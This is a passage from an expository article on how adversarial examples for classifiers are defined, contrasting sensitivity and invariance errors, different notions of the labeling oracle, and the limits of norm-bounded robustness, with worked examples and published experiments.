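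The 2019 paper formally adopted the strict version, requiring $O(x^*) = O(x)$. For final class labels, its two definitions are symmetric, and neither covers the mixed case. The paper ends by saying it is unclear whether the two kinds together capture all possible attacks of this sort. Under these definitions, they do not for tasks with three or more classes, because the mixed case can occur there.

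Tramèr and colleagues dropped the oracle from the sensitivity definition in 2020. They use the narrow definition, so when the label-preservation assumption fails, it also counts the cases in the bottom row of the table as errors, although the classifier is right in them. Their invariance definition still uses the oracle's label for $x^*$, so swapping $f$ and $O$ does not turn one definition into the other.

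The 2020 definitions also require the classifier to label the starting input $x$ correctly, while the 2018 and 2019 definitions of an invariance error do not. Suppose the classifier labels an 8 as a 3, and an attacker then redraws the image as a genuine 3. If the classifier still labels it 3, both earlier definitions count this as an invariance error because the oracle's label has changed and the classifier's has not, even though the classifier is now right.

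*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing both $f(x^*)$ and $O(x^*)$ with the original label $y$. A sensitivity error has $f(x^*) \neq y$ and $O(x^*) = y$, and an invariance error has $f(x^*) = y$ and $O(x^*) \neq y$. The two conditions are still mirror images, and either one guarantees that $f$ and $O$ disagree about $x^*$, whatever label the classifier gave the original input.

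### The trivial attack

Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 definition of an invariance error limits how far $x^*$ may be from $x$. Tramèr and colleagues object that this makes the attack trivial. Given an image of an 8, the attacker can search unaltered images of other digits for one that the classifier misclassifies as an 8. Substituting that image changes the oracle's label but not the classifier's, yet the attacker has only found a test error.

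The same trick produces sensitivity errors. The attacker starts with an 8 that the classifier labels correctly and replaces it with a different 8 that the classifier labels as a 3. So the objection applies to both kinds of error when the size of the change is unlimited. It amounts to the symmetry argument, which works because any point in the error region counts as a changed version of any starting input.

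The 2018 sensitivity definition and both 2019 definitions require an algorithm to create $x^*$ from $x$. The 2019 paper includes this condition to separate attacks from inputs that the model gets wrong without an attacker's help. The condition does little to separate the two, because an algorithm can satisfy it by ignoring most of its input and returning a stored digit that the model misreads.

The reply of Tramèr and colleagues is to limit the distance. Their invariance error has to satisfy

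$$
f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon,
$$

with $x$ correctly classified. An unrelated digit is usually too far away to qualify. This makes the definition informative, because it now says something about how the classifier behaves near a particular input. The price is the symmetry between points, since the attacker may no longer begin anywhere.

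### What a distance limit does to the symmetry

Inside a norm ball around a correctly classified $x$, a sensitivity error requires the classifier's label to change, while an invariance error requires the oracle's label to change. The label-preservation assumption holds the oracle's label constant throughout the ball, so research that relied on it encountered only sensitivity errors. If the classifier's label is constant instead, only invariance errors can occur. A certificate proves that the classifier's label is constant, so it rules out sensitivity errors but not invariance errors.

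Tramèr and colleagues construct a task in which the radius decides which kind appears. Stripped of some noisy features that play no part here, it is a version of the two-bit example with real numbers. The first feature is always $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, and its sign is the correct label. The second is $+1$ or $-1$ and nearly always has the same sign as the first. The classifier answers with the sign of the second feature. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, an attacker may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$:

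- Below 1/2, the attacker can change neither sign, so there are no errors to find near an input whose signs agree.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the attacker can reverse the first feature's sign but not the second's. Only invariance errors are available.
- Above 1, the attacker can reverse either sign, and both kinds are available.

The point $(-0.1, 1)$ is an invariance error when reached from $(1/2, 1)$, at a distance of 0.6, and a sensitivity error when reached from $(-1/2, -1)$, at a distance of 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.99$ the classifier's norm-bounded robust accuracy is almost perfect, yet from every input the attacker can reach a point where the classifier disagrees with the oracle. If the first feature were the larger one, the middle range would contain only sensitivity errors.

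### Two spheres

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced a synthetic task that provides a less lopsided case. Each input is a point in a high-dimensional space, drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer has radius 1.3, a value the paper calls arbitrary. The correct label is the sphere the point lies on, so the point's distance from the center determines the label.

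In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues use 500 dimensions and a classifier that doesn't use the last 10. It computes the length of the other 490 coordinates and labels the point "outer" if this exceeds a threshold. The 490 coordinates usually contain about 98% of the squared length, so the classifier is right on nearly all test points. But it can only underestimate a point's distance from the center, so it may label an outer point "inner" but, provided the threshold is above 1, never the reverse.

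An attacker exploits this by increasing the length of the part of the point in the 10 unseen coordinates. To cause a sensitivity error, the attacker starts from an outer point and shrinks the seen part while enlarging the unseen part, keeping the point on the outer sphere, until the classifier labels it "inner". To cause an invariance error, the attacker starts from an inner point and enlarges only the unseen part until the point lies on the outer sphere, while the classifier still labels it "inner". Both attacks end in the same region, the part of the outer sphere where the seen length is below the threshold.

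Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance each has to move. The threshold is 1.15, halfway between the radii. A typical point has a seen length of $\sqrt{490/500}$ times its radius and an unseen length of $\sqrt{10/500}$ times its radius.

| | Seen length | Unseen length | Distance from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical outer point | 1.287 | 0.184 | 1.3 |
| Typical inner point | 0.990 | 0.141 | 1 |
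| Edge of the error region | 1.150 | 0.606 | 1.3 |

The shortest move changes the two lengths and leaves the directions of the seen and unseen parts alone, so the distances to the edge are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{from the outer point:}\quad & \sqrt{(1.287 - 1.150)^2 + (0.606 - 0.184)^2} \approx 0.44, \\
\text{from the inner point:}\quad & \sqrt{(1.150 - 0.990)^2 + (0.606 - 0.141)^2} \approx 0.49.
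\end{aligned}
$$

If the inner point lies on the line from the center to the outer point, both attackers reach the same $x^*$. With $\varepsilon = 0.46$, however, only the attacker who starts on the outer sphere can reach it, so the classifier's fault appears only as a sensitivity error. The difference between the two distances is small, about as large as the variation among individual points (a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 for outer points and 0.03 for inner ones), so at that radius some inner points are within reach and some outer points are not.

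These distances differ from those in the 2019 experiment. That paper sets the threshold from the training data, which puts it a little below 1.15 and makes both distances slightly longer. Its attack on inner points also keeps all the seen coordinates fixed, so all the extra length must come from the unseen part. This takes a move of about 0.70 from a typical inner point. The shorter route lets the seen length rise from 0.99 to just under the threshold, which doesn't change the classifier's answer. Comparing the paper's two attacks would therefore make the invariance error look harder to reach than it is.

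Training can produce a classifier that disregards part of its input. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that networks trained on this task had learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions while remaining almost perfectly accurate.

### When the data come mostly from one class

The symmetry also depends on having starting inputs in both classes, because an attacker can produce only invariance errors from points on the inner sphere and only sensitivity errors from points on the outer one. Suppose 90% of the test points are on the inner sphere and the attacker may move as far as necessary along or between the spheres. A search for sensitivity errors succeeds only on the 10% of points on the outer sphere, so the classifier appears 90% robust. A search for invariance errors succeeds on the other 90%. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that uneven sampling makes it easier to miss a failure when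 testing for only one kind of error.

In the two-bit example, removing (1,1) from the data has a milder effect. The two kinds of error then occur on different inputs, with (0,1) being only a sensitivity error and (1,0) only an invariance error.

In language tasks, the attacks themselves have this imbalance. Chen and colleagues look for sensitivity errors by replacing any number of words with synonyms, and for invariance errors by replacing one word with its antonym. In one task, a language model had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. It correctly judged a question about the difference between analog and digital systems and a rewording of it to be duplicates. When "digital" became "digitized", the model answered that they were not duplicates. When "difference" became "sameness", it still answered that they were, with more confidence than before.

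The antonym attack starts only from duplicates, because an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into the same question. Each kind of error has its own set of permitted changes, so exchanging $f$ and $O$ turns one definition into the other only if we also exchange the sets. An input that is one antonym away from a duplicate pair might not be reachable by substituting synonyms in any non-duplicate pair that the model gets right.

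Neither set guarantees what happens to the true label. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", where "competition" is a listed synonym for "race" but changes the meaning. Changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather, however, may not affect whether a second sentence follows from it. The word lists stand in for the oracle, as a norm ball does for images.

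### Inputs without a label

So far we have treated $f$ and $O$ as functions of the same type. In most image tasks they are not, because the oracle can give the no-label answer but the classifier has to choose a class.

Suppose an attacker turns a 3 into a scribble and the classifier still outputs 3. This looks like an invariance error, because the oracle's label has changed from 3 to $\bot$ and the classifier's has not. The reverse error would be to output $\bot$ for a clear 3, which is impossible for a classifier that has no $\bot$ output. Choosing a different starting input wouldn't make the scribble a sensitivity error either, since the attacker would have to start from a scribble for which the classifier correctly output $\bot$. Tramèr and colleagues exclude the case by requiring $O(x^*) \neq \bot$.

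Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies these excluded inputs. His algorithm makes a large, visible change to an image and adjusts it so that the network keeps its original, correct answer. Where the usual attack has an upper limit on distance, this one has a lower limit:

$$
\|x^* - x\| > \varepsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^*) = y.
$$

The condition doesn't contain $O(x^*)$. It uses a large distance as a sign that the image has lost its label, much as the usual sensitivity definition uses a small distance as a sign that the label has stayed the same. Both inferences can be wrong. Moving a digit a few pixels to the left, for example, can change many pixel values without making it any harder to read.

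On CIFAR-10, the attacked network gave the same label for every image, with almost complete confidence, even after changes about as large as the image content. To estimate whether the images were still recognizable, Borji tested them on a second network that was not used in the attack, and it labeled 48.5% of them correctly at the largest distance. In a small pilot, five people labeled images with the option to answer "cannot tell", and their answers were consistent with this result. On MNIST, a second network also gave the original label in about 97% of cases. Many of those digits may have kept their correct label, in which case the first network made no error on them.

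### Inside the classifier

Several definitions also use the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. In their 2018 definition, Jacobsen and colleagues allow "the classifier's answer does not change" to mean that a hidden layer does not change, or that the scores for all classes (the *logits*) do not change. Both requirements are stricter than keeping the same final answer, because if a layer has identical values for two inputs, everything computed from it is identical too, including the final answer.

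They met the strict requirement with a network that runs in both directions. For each image it outputs as many numbers as the image contains, and it classifies the image using only the first few, which are the class scores. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backward to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, all thousand class probabilities matched. For an ordinary network that doesn't run backward, they searched with gradient steps and found images whose scores matched approximately.

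This version largely avoids the trivial-attack objection, because a misclassified test image will rarely have exactly the same scores as another image. But it has no symmetric counterpart, because a panel of people can give us a label, but there are no class scores behind it that we could hold constant while the classifier's answer changes.

Under the 2019 definition, a sensitivity error can also be an image that the classifier labels correctly. The definition counts $x^*$ as a sensitivity error at a hidden layer if the layer's values move by more than an amount $\delta$ that the attacker chooses, while the oracle's label stays the same. The values can move that far without changing the classifier's label.

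At this level, reducing one fault need not affect the other. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear map, which multiplies the input by a matrix. The map's sensitivity depends on the direction the matrix stretches most, and its invariance depends on the directions the matrix shrinks most or flattens completely. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 100 and another by 0 is both extremely sensitive and extremely invariant. Replacing the 100 with a 1 reduces the sensitivity but leaves the invariance unchanged.

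Results for hidden layers may even be the opposite of results for final answers. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that differently labeled images with nearly equal scores are hard to produce for networks trained to resist small changes. When they tested the final answers of such networks under bounded changes, they found more invariance. Both results can hold because many different sets of scores lead to the same answer.

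### The cost of asking the oracle

A computer can query $f$ millions of times and, if $f$ is a neural network, calculate which small change to the input would alter the output fastest. It can do neither when $O$ is a panel of people. This matters less in a search for sensitivity errors, where the attacker can use the computer to find an input that changes $f$'s label and assume that $O$'s label stays the same. An invariance error requires $O$'s label to change, and the attacker has no comparable way to find where that happens. Tramèr and colleagues automated this search on MNIST with some success, at several minutes per image, but got better results when a person edited the digits.

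The difference also matters in adversarial training, which gives a changed input the label of its starting input. By definition, that label is correct for sensitivity errors and wrong for invariance errors. In the two-bit example, if an attacker reaches (0,1) from (0,0), the copied label is 0, which is correct and would help repair the classifier. If the attacker starts from (1,1) instead, the copied label is 1, which is wrong and reinforces the classifier's mistake.

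Rauter and colleagues tried both kinds of label on MNIST by retraining a network on 500 digits generated with the automated method of Tramèr and colleagues. In one case they kept the starting image's label, and in the other they used the most common answer from ten people. Accuracy on ordinary test digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% with the copied labels, but only to 95.0% with the human labels. The 7.9% is below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that more went wrong in the first case than a few bad labels. Even the human labels did not reduce invariance errors, as accuracy on a hundred digits that people had altered by hand went from 80.0% to 77.9%.

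## Who or what counts as the oracle

Rauter and colleagues took the most common answer from ten people as the correct label of an altered digit. Other researchers use a standard of correctness that people only approximate, the most probable label given the data, or a mechanical test of the input. All of these oracles give the same label to an ordinary photograph of a panda, but they can give different labels to the inputs an attacker makes, so one researcher can count a classifier's answer as an error while another counts the same answer as correct.

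### An absolute standard

Goodfellow defines a model's error as a departure from "some absolute standard of correct behavior". In object recognition, human labelers might be the best approximation to that standard, but he denies that their perception defines it. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and he would like a system that is harder to fool than a person, which makes sense only if there is a right answer that people can miss.

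Some tasks clearly have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people think. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Most people in a hurry would probably call 8,633 prime, but it is 89 × 97, so a classifier for this task should label it composite.

The natural standard for labeling a photograph is what was in front of the camera. Goodfellow knew that his picture of fruit in a mesh bag showed an apple, because he had taken the picture. His family's top guess was also an apple, but they were not sure.

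The real class of an altered photograph is harder to define. Once an attacker has changed the pixels, the image probably no longer matches any real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues call defining its real class philosophically difficult. Believing in an absolute standard doesn't give a researcher a way to label new inputs like these. In practice, Elsayed and colleagues rely on the label-preservation assumption and reuse the label that people gave the unaltered photograph.

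### The verdict of a panel

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) treat a group of human annotators as the oracle for images. If the annotators' collective verdict makes a label correct, there is no independent fact for them to get right or wrong.

The panel's verdict $P(x)$ can be treated as a classifier. If the oracle $O$ is $P$, this classifier's error region is empty, so no attacker can fool the panel. Elsayed and colleagues cite this as a reason not to define adversarial examples by human judgment, since doing so would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition. If $O$ is instead an absolute standard, $P$ and $O$ are different functions, and an attacker can look for inputs on which they differ.

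A member of the panel can still be wrong by disagreeing with the rest. A panel that sees an image for a fraction of a second can be wrong by the standard of one that studies it for a minute.

This account is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Writing exists to be read, so if every reader sees a shape as a 5, it is hard to say what would make it anything else. But a poisonous mushroom is still poisonous even if everyone who sees its photograph thinks it is edible.

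### The most probable label

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, take the correct label from the data distribution $p$, which produces inputs together with their labels. For an input $x$ with label $y$, a changed input $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

$$
f(x^*) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid x^*) > p(y' \mid x^*) \ \text{ for every other label } y'.
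$$

$p(y \mid x^*)$ is the probability that an input equal to $x^*$ has label $y$. The oracle gives $x^*$ the most probable label, and the attacker must not have changed that label.

Their toy example has two equally common classes. Every input in class 1 is the number 0, and every input in class −1 is the number $\varepsilon$. A classifier can easily separate the classes perfectly, but its answer changes if an attacker who can move inputs by $\varepsilon$ turns a 0 into an $\varepsilon$. The new answer is correct, because at $\varepsilon$ the probability of class 1 is 0 and that of class −1 is 1, so the true label has changed too. The example therefore does not show that an accurate classifier cannot be robust.

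Stutz and colleagues make the same objection to Tsipras and colleagues, who had used a synthetic dataset to argue that no model can be both robust and accurate. In a simplified version, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The first feature equals $y$ with probability 0.9, and the second is normally distributed around $3y$ with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6, which takes a typical class-1 input from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, -3)$. By Bayes's rule, the odds are then

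$$
\frac{p(y = 1 \mid x^*)}{p(y = -1 \mid x^*)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{-6^2/2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-7}.
$$

The first feature still favors class 1, but class −1 is now about seven million times as likely. The attacker has changed the true label, so this is not an adversarial example under that definition.

The objection depends on how far apart the classes are. If the second feature is centered on $0.5y$ and the attacker may shift it by 1, the odds after the shift are $9 \times e^{-1/2}$, or about 5.5 to 1 in favor of class 1. Class 1 is still the most probable label, so a classifier that changes its prediction is wrong. Stutz and colleagues note that other definitions may lead to different conclusions about the trade-off.

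### Inputs that the data never contain

An input has a most probable label only if the data distribution can produce it. Stutz and colleagues limit their definition to such inputs and leave a more general one to future work. This is a serious limitation because ordinary attacks mostly produce images that the distribution cannot produce. For example, some background pixels in EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, have the same value in every image, so an attack that changes one of them creates an image with zero probability.

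To test how general this is, they built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, rotated, sheared and scaled at random, so they knew the exact process behind every image. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image that the process could produce with the same letter and font. The search almost always returned the original image, so the attacks had moved the letters almost directly away from the set of possible images, into a region where $p(y \mid x^*)$ is undefined.

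The oracle therefore has to do more than the best possible classifier for the data. Petersen and Zech's oracle agrees with the most probable label wherever data occur, but it also has to label inputs outside the data, such as the speckled panda, and it can answer that an input has no label.

A two-dimensional version of one of their examples shows why this matters. All the data lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, and the oracle labels every point in the plane by the sign of its first coordinate, $x_1$. The classifier instead uses the sign of $0.1x_1 + x_2$. On the axis $x_2$ is 0, so the classifier correctly labels every input that can occur.

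An attacker starts at $(0.5, 0)$ and moves down to $(0.5, -0.06)$. The classifier now computes $0.05 - 0.06$, which is negative, so its answer changes. The oracle's label stays the same because its boundary is 0.5 away from the starting point, about eight times as far as the attacker moved. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so we cannot tell from the data which is right at the new point.

Petersen and Zech also point out that the best classifier for the data has no adversarial examples if every possible input either occurs in the data or belongs to no class. Image tasks don't meet this condition, because people recognize many pictures that no camera would produce.

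### A mechanical check

In some security tasks, a machine can test the property directly. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2016), who altered malicious PDF files until a classifier labeled them harmless. To check that an altered file was still malicious, they opened it in a sandbox, a virtual machine with a PDF reader, and recorded what it did, including its network activity. If its behavior matched the original file's, the true label had not changed.

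The attack evaded two classifiers every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' use of superficial features, such as whether the file contains a long comment section, that have nothing to do with whether it is malicious. They also explain that the classifier serves as a quick substitute for the sandbox, because running every file is slow and takes a lot of computation.

A sandbox can still be wrong about how a file would behave on a victim's computer, because malware that stays inactive in the virtual machine looks harmless. A primality test doesn't have this problem, because the calculation itself settles whether the number is prime.

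### Five hard cases

The table applies the four accounts to inputs on which they are likely to disagree.

| Input | Absolute standard | Panel's verdict | Most probable label | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spider photograph that looks like a snake at a glance | spider | depends on viewing time | undefined if the data cannot contain it | none |
| Two equal lines that look unequal | equal | unequal | depends on who labeled the data | equal, by ruler |
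| Shape halfway between a 3 and a 5 | unclear | depends on the voting rule | whichever digit its writers more often meant | none |
| Pure noise in a digit task | no label | no label, if members may abstain | usually undefined | none |
| Photograph of a dhole, an Asian wild dog | dhole | depends on the members' expertise | dhole, if the data's labels are accurate | genetic test of the animal |

Optical illusions are the worst case for using a human panel as the oracle. If the panel's verdict defines the truth, two equal lines that look unequal count as unequal, and a classifier that measures them correctly counts as wrong. Defining the truth as the most probable label has the same problem if the people who labeled the data judged by eye.

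The halfway digit is a problem for the absolute standard. That standard could be what the writer meant, but an image made by averaging two digits has no writer. The definition of Stutz and colleagues also gives no label when the two digits are equally probable, because it requires one label to be strictly more probable than the rest.

The most probable label is undefined for a noise input only if the distribution cannot produce that input. A normal distribution gives positive density to every value, however extreme. In the dataset with two features, the point $(1, 100)$ is far from anything that would occur in practice, yet class 1 is overwhelmingly more probable there, even though a person might well call the input meaningless.

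Goodfellow uses the dhole, one of ImageNet's thousand classes, to show that people are not always good at the benchmark. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by merging ImageNet's narrow classes into six familiar ones, because typical participants might not recognize a "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Labels from ordinary people are more trustworthy when the task requires only distinctions they can make.

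### Experiments on human perception

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images that fool neural networks also fool people. They built the images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 levels, enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then had a little over two seconds to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

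People might do worse on these images only because the changes make the photographs harder to see. As a control, the experimenters turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This disturbs the picture about as much, but the change no longer lines up with what the picture shows. The table gives the number of participants who were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the two kinds of comparison image. Many participants were in more than one group.

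| Group | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on images with the upside-down change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the adversarial changes had no special effect, about half the participants would do worse with them than with the upside-down ones. The actual shares were between 63% and 72%. Averaged over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$).

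A further test used photographs that belonged to neither class. For example, participants might have to call an airplane a cat or a dog after the experimenters had altered it so that the networks classified it as a dog. In all three groups, participants chose the networks' label more than half the time. Poorer image quality can't explain this, because it would not favor one wrong answer over the other.

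Whether Elsayed and colleagues fooled their participants depends on who counts as the oracle. They argue that they did, because people with no time limit generally still saw the original class. Hurried participants often mistook one altered image of a spider for a snake, and an email survey of 13 participants checked how people labeled it when they could take their time. So the hurried participants were wrong by the standard of unhurried ones. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an attempt to fool unhurried people would need a better source of truth than human labeling.

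They also show a picture, not used in the experiment, of a cat that already resembled a dog and, after alteration, looks like one even when people study it for a long time. If the original label stays correct regardless of the alteration, the picture fools people. But if a panel decides the correct label and says "dog", the label has changed, and a classifier that still answers "cat" has made an invariance error.

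A change can also affect people's perception without changing the oracle's label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle image changes affect human perception. But if a change reduces the share of people who see an elephant from 100% to 90%, the majority label is still "elephant".

Other experiments test whether people can anticipate the label a machine gives. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone report that people can do this to some extent for adversarial images. In their first experiment, participants rejected the network's label for only 3 of 48 images when the alternative was a random label from the same set. Zhou and Firestone consider these three better adversarial examples than the rest, and suggest that researchers include human testing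 when they make adversarial examples.

However, people can anticipate a network's label without believing it. They might expect the network to call yellow and black stripes a school bus without seeing a bus themselves. Their agreement with the network may also be weaker than it seems. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement varied widely between people and between images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses, with participants using superficial features such as color to choose among the few labels on offer. Five further experiments varied the images, the answer options and the attack algorithm, among other things. With these factors controlled, agreement fell to near chance.

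### Turning a panel into a function

The formulas in this literature need an oracle that returns one label for each input, and Wang and colleagues assume one that is free of noise. Actual panels disagree, so researchers need a rule for combining the answers. Let $v_c(x)$ be the share of the panel that chooses class $c$, and let $\tau$ be an agreement threshold above one half. The panel's label is then

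$$
O_\tau(x) =
\begin{cases}
c & \text{if } v_c(x) \ge \tau, \\
\bot & \text{if no class reaches } \tau.
\end{cases}
$$

Tramèr and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 70% on MNIST.

To see how much the threshold matters, suppose an attacker alters 100 handwritten 3s and the classifier outputs 3 for all of them. Ten people then label each image as a 3 or a 5. The number of people who choose 5 is zero for 40 images, four for 20, six for 15, eight for 10, and ten for 15. The last three columns give the classifier's error rate under different ways of handling images without a label.

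| Threshold | Labeled 3 | Labeled 5 | No label | Not counted as errors | Left out of the total | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 40 | 25 | 35 | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 15 | 45 | 15% | 27% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% can lower the error rate from 40% to 15% or raise it to 60%, even though the classifier and everyone's answers stay the same. The result depends on whether images without a label are excluded, as in Tramèr and colleagues' definition, or counted, as in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's.

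The size of the panel also matters. If 60% of all people would read an image as a 5, it should have no label at a threshold of 70%. But a random panel of ten has a 38% chance of including at least seven who read a 5, which would give the image a label. With a hundred people, the chance of reaching 70% is about 2%. So it makes sense to treat the oracle as the answer a whole population would give, and any actual panel's answer as an estimate of it.

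The instructions also affect the labels. In the airplane test, participants could answer only "cat" or "dog", so every answer was wrong. A panel allowed to abstain could have given the no-label answer, and one allowed to name any object would probably have said "airplane". Viewing time matters too, as the altered spider shows. A panel's verdict is well defined only once researchers have fixed who is on it, how long they look, what they may answer and how much agreement a label requires.

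### Models in place of people

Human labelers are slow and expensive, which is a reason to use another model instead. *SCOOTER* (2025) tests whether a model can do a related task, detecting altered images, as part of a framework for evaluating attacks that have no norm limit and are meant to produce natural-looking images. In the experiments, 346 people gave more than 34,000 ratings, and they could tell that images had been altered for all six attacks. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), consistently flagged the altered images for four, so the paper recommends it only for preliminary screening.

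Noticing that an image has been altered is also a different task from naming its class. A green-tinted photo of a dog looks altered but still shows a dog, and a 3 skillfully redrawn as a 5 can look natural, so ratings of how natural an image looks can't identify invariance errors.

A model used to label classes might also make the same mistakes as the classifier it is meant to check. Elsayed and colleagues built images to fool ten networks, and the images also fooled two other networks, not used to build them, between 57% and 89% of the time.

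Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 altered images, and the substitute labeler gives the same wrong answer on 60 of those 100. The labeler also mislabels 45 of the 900 images that the classifier gets right. Counting disagreements between the two gives 85 errors, close to the true total of 100, but only 40 of the 85 are real. A substitute can thus give roughly the right error rate even when most of the images it flags are ones the classifier labeled correctly. To detect this, researchers have to compare the substitute's labels with people's on the attacked images, because good agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of agreement on images chosen to make networks fail.

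## Why a simple distance cannot replace the oracle

Most researchers label altered images by copying the starting image's label to every image within a fixed distance, rather than using a panel or a substitute model. This raises the question of whether a better distance would make the copying safe. Tramèr and colleagues prove that any distance able to fully replace the oracle would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. However, the property they require of that distance is much stronger than what is needed for safe copying.

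### The label-change distance

The *label-change distance* of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change that puts it in another class:

$$
\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\, \|\Delta\| \;:\; O(x+\Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\} \,\big\}.
$$

Turning a 3 into a scribble doesn't count, because a scribble has no label.

The handwritten 3 from earlier becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so its label-change distance in $\ell_0$ is at most 20. Any altered image that people place in a new class gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, but proving a lower bound requires the oracle's label for every input closer to $x$ than that bound. It is therefore much easier to show that a radius is too large than that it is small enough.

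### What a fixed radius forces

Suppose $f$ passes the norm-bounded test at $x$, so it gives the correct label of $x$ to every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Let $x_2$ be the nearest input to $x$ of another class, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and let $x_1$ be an input with the same label as $x$ but farther from $x$ than $x_2$ is.

- If $\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains $x_2$. The classifier gives $x_2$ the label of $x$ and the oracle does not, so $f$ *must* make an invariance error.
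- If $\varepsilon < \varepsilon^*(x)$, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are outside the ball, and passing the test at $x$ implies nothing about either. The classifier *may* misclassify $x_1$, which is a sensitivity error if its answer changes there, but it need not.

(Tramèr and colleagues group the case $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*(x)$ with the smaller radii. It belongs with the larger ones, because the ball includes its edge.)

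For example, suppose the task is to say whether a number is above zero, and the radius is 0.5. A classifier that passes at 0.2 answers "yes" from −0.3 to 0.7, which is wrong from −0.3 to 0. A classifier that passes at 0.9 answers "yes" from 0.4 to 1.4, which is correct throughout. It might still wrongly answer "no" at 0.3, but it doesn't have to, since a classifier that checks the sign passes at 0.9 and is also right at 0.3.

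Better training cannot remove the forced error, because it follows from passing the test. The oracle avoids the other error. Tramèr and colleagues describe a fundamental tradeoff between the two kinds of error. This is accurate for the training goal, since robustness at a fixed radius cannot guarantee that a model is free of both, but it doesn't imply that every classifier makes one or the other.

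The forced errors also limit how high a classifier can score without making invariance errors. Suppose 30% of test inputs have a label-change distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The oracle fails the norm-bounded test on those inputs, so its score is at most 70%. A classifier that scores 90% must therefore pass on some inputs where the oracle fails. These inputs make up at least 20% of all test inputs, and each has an invariance error in its ball.

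Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two ImageNet photographs. In the first, they replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of size 19 in $\ell_2$. Random noise of the same size, added to the original photograph, is imperceptible. In the second, they replace a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of size 22, and again show random noise of equal size for comparison.

The $\ell_2$ distance adds up squared differences, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same $\ell_2$ size as a tiny change to all of them. If the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, noise of $\ell_2$ size 19 typically shifts each color value by about 0.05. A change of the same size could instead shift every color value in about 480 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, by half its range. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any image dataset with small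 objects, because a small $\ell_2$ change is enough to cover up a small object.

They overstate the problem when they conclude that enforcing robustness at a fixed $\ell_2$ radius will necessarily make a classifier either sensitive to the noise or invariant to the pineapple. Robustness at a radius of 19 or more does force the classifier to label the pineapple "goldfinch", but at a smaller radius it can still label both pictures correctly, as a person would.

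Other norms have the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues cite an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 that can make an image of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. A random change of the same size does not alter what a viewer recognizes in the image.

### A distance that would do the oracle's job

The dilemma arises because an input of another class can be closer to $x$ than an input of its own class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if this never happens. For all inputs $x$, $x_1$ and $x_2$,

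$$
O(x_1) = O(x) \ \text{ and } \ O(x_2) \neq O(x) \quad \text{imply} \quad \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).
$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}$ can be any function that takes two inputs and returns a number, such as a norm. The paper's Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input. The proof shows how to convert either one into the other.

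Suppose we have an aligned distance and one correctly labeled example of each class, $a_1, \dots, a_C$. To classify an input $x$, we find the nearest example and return its label. If the correct label is $y$, then $a_y$ has the same label as $x$ and the other examples do not. Alignment gives

$$
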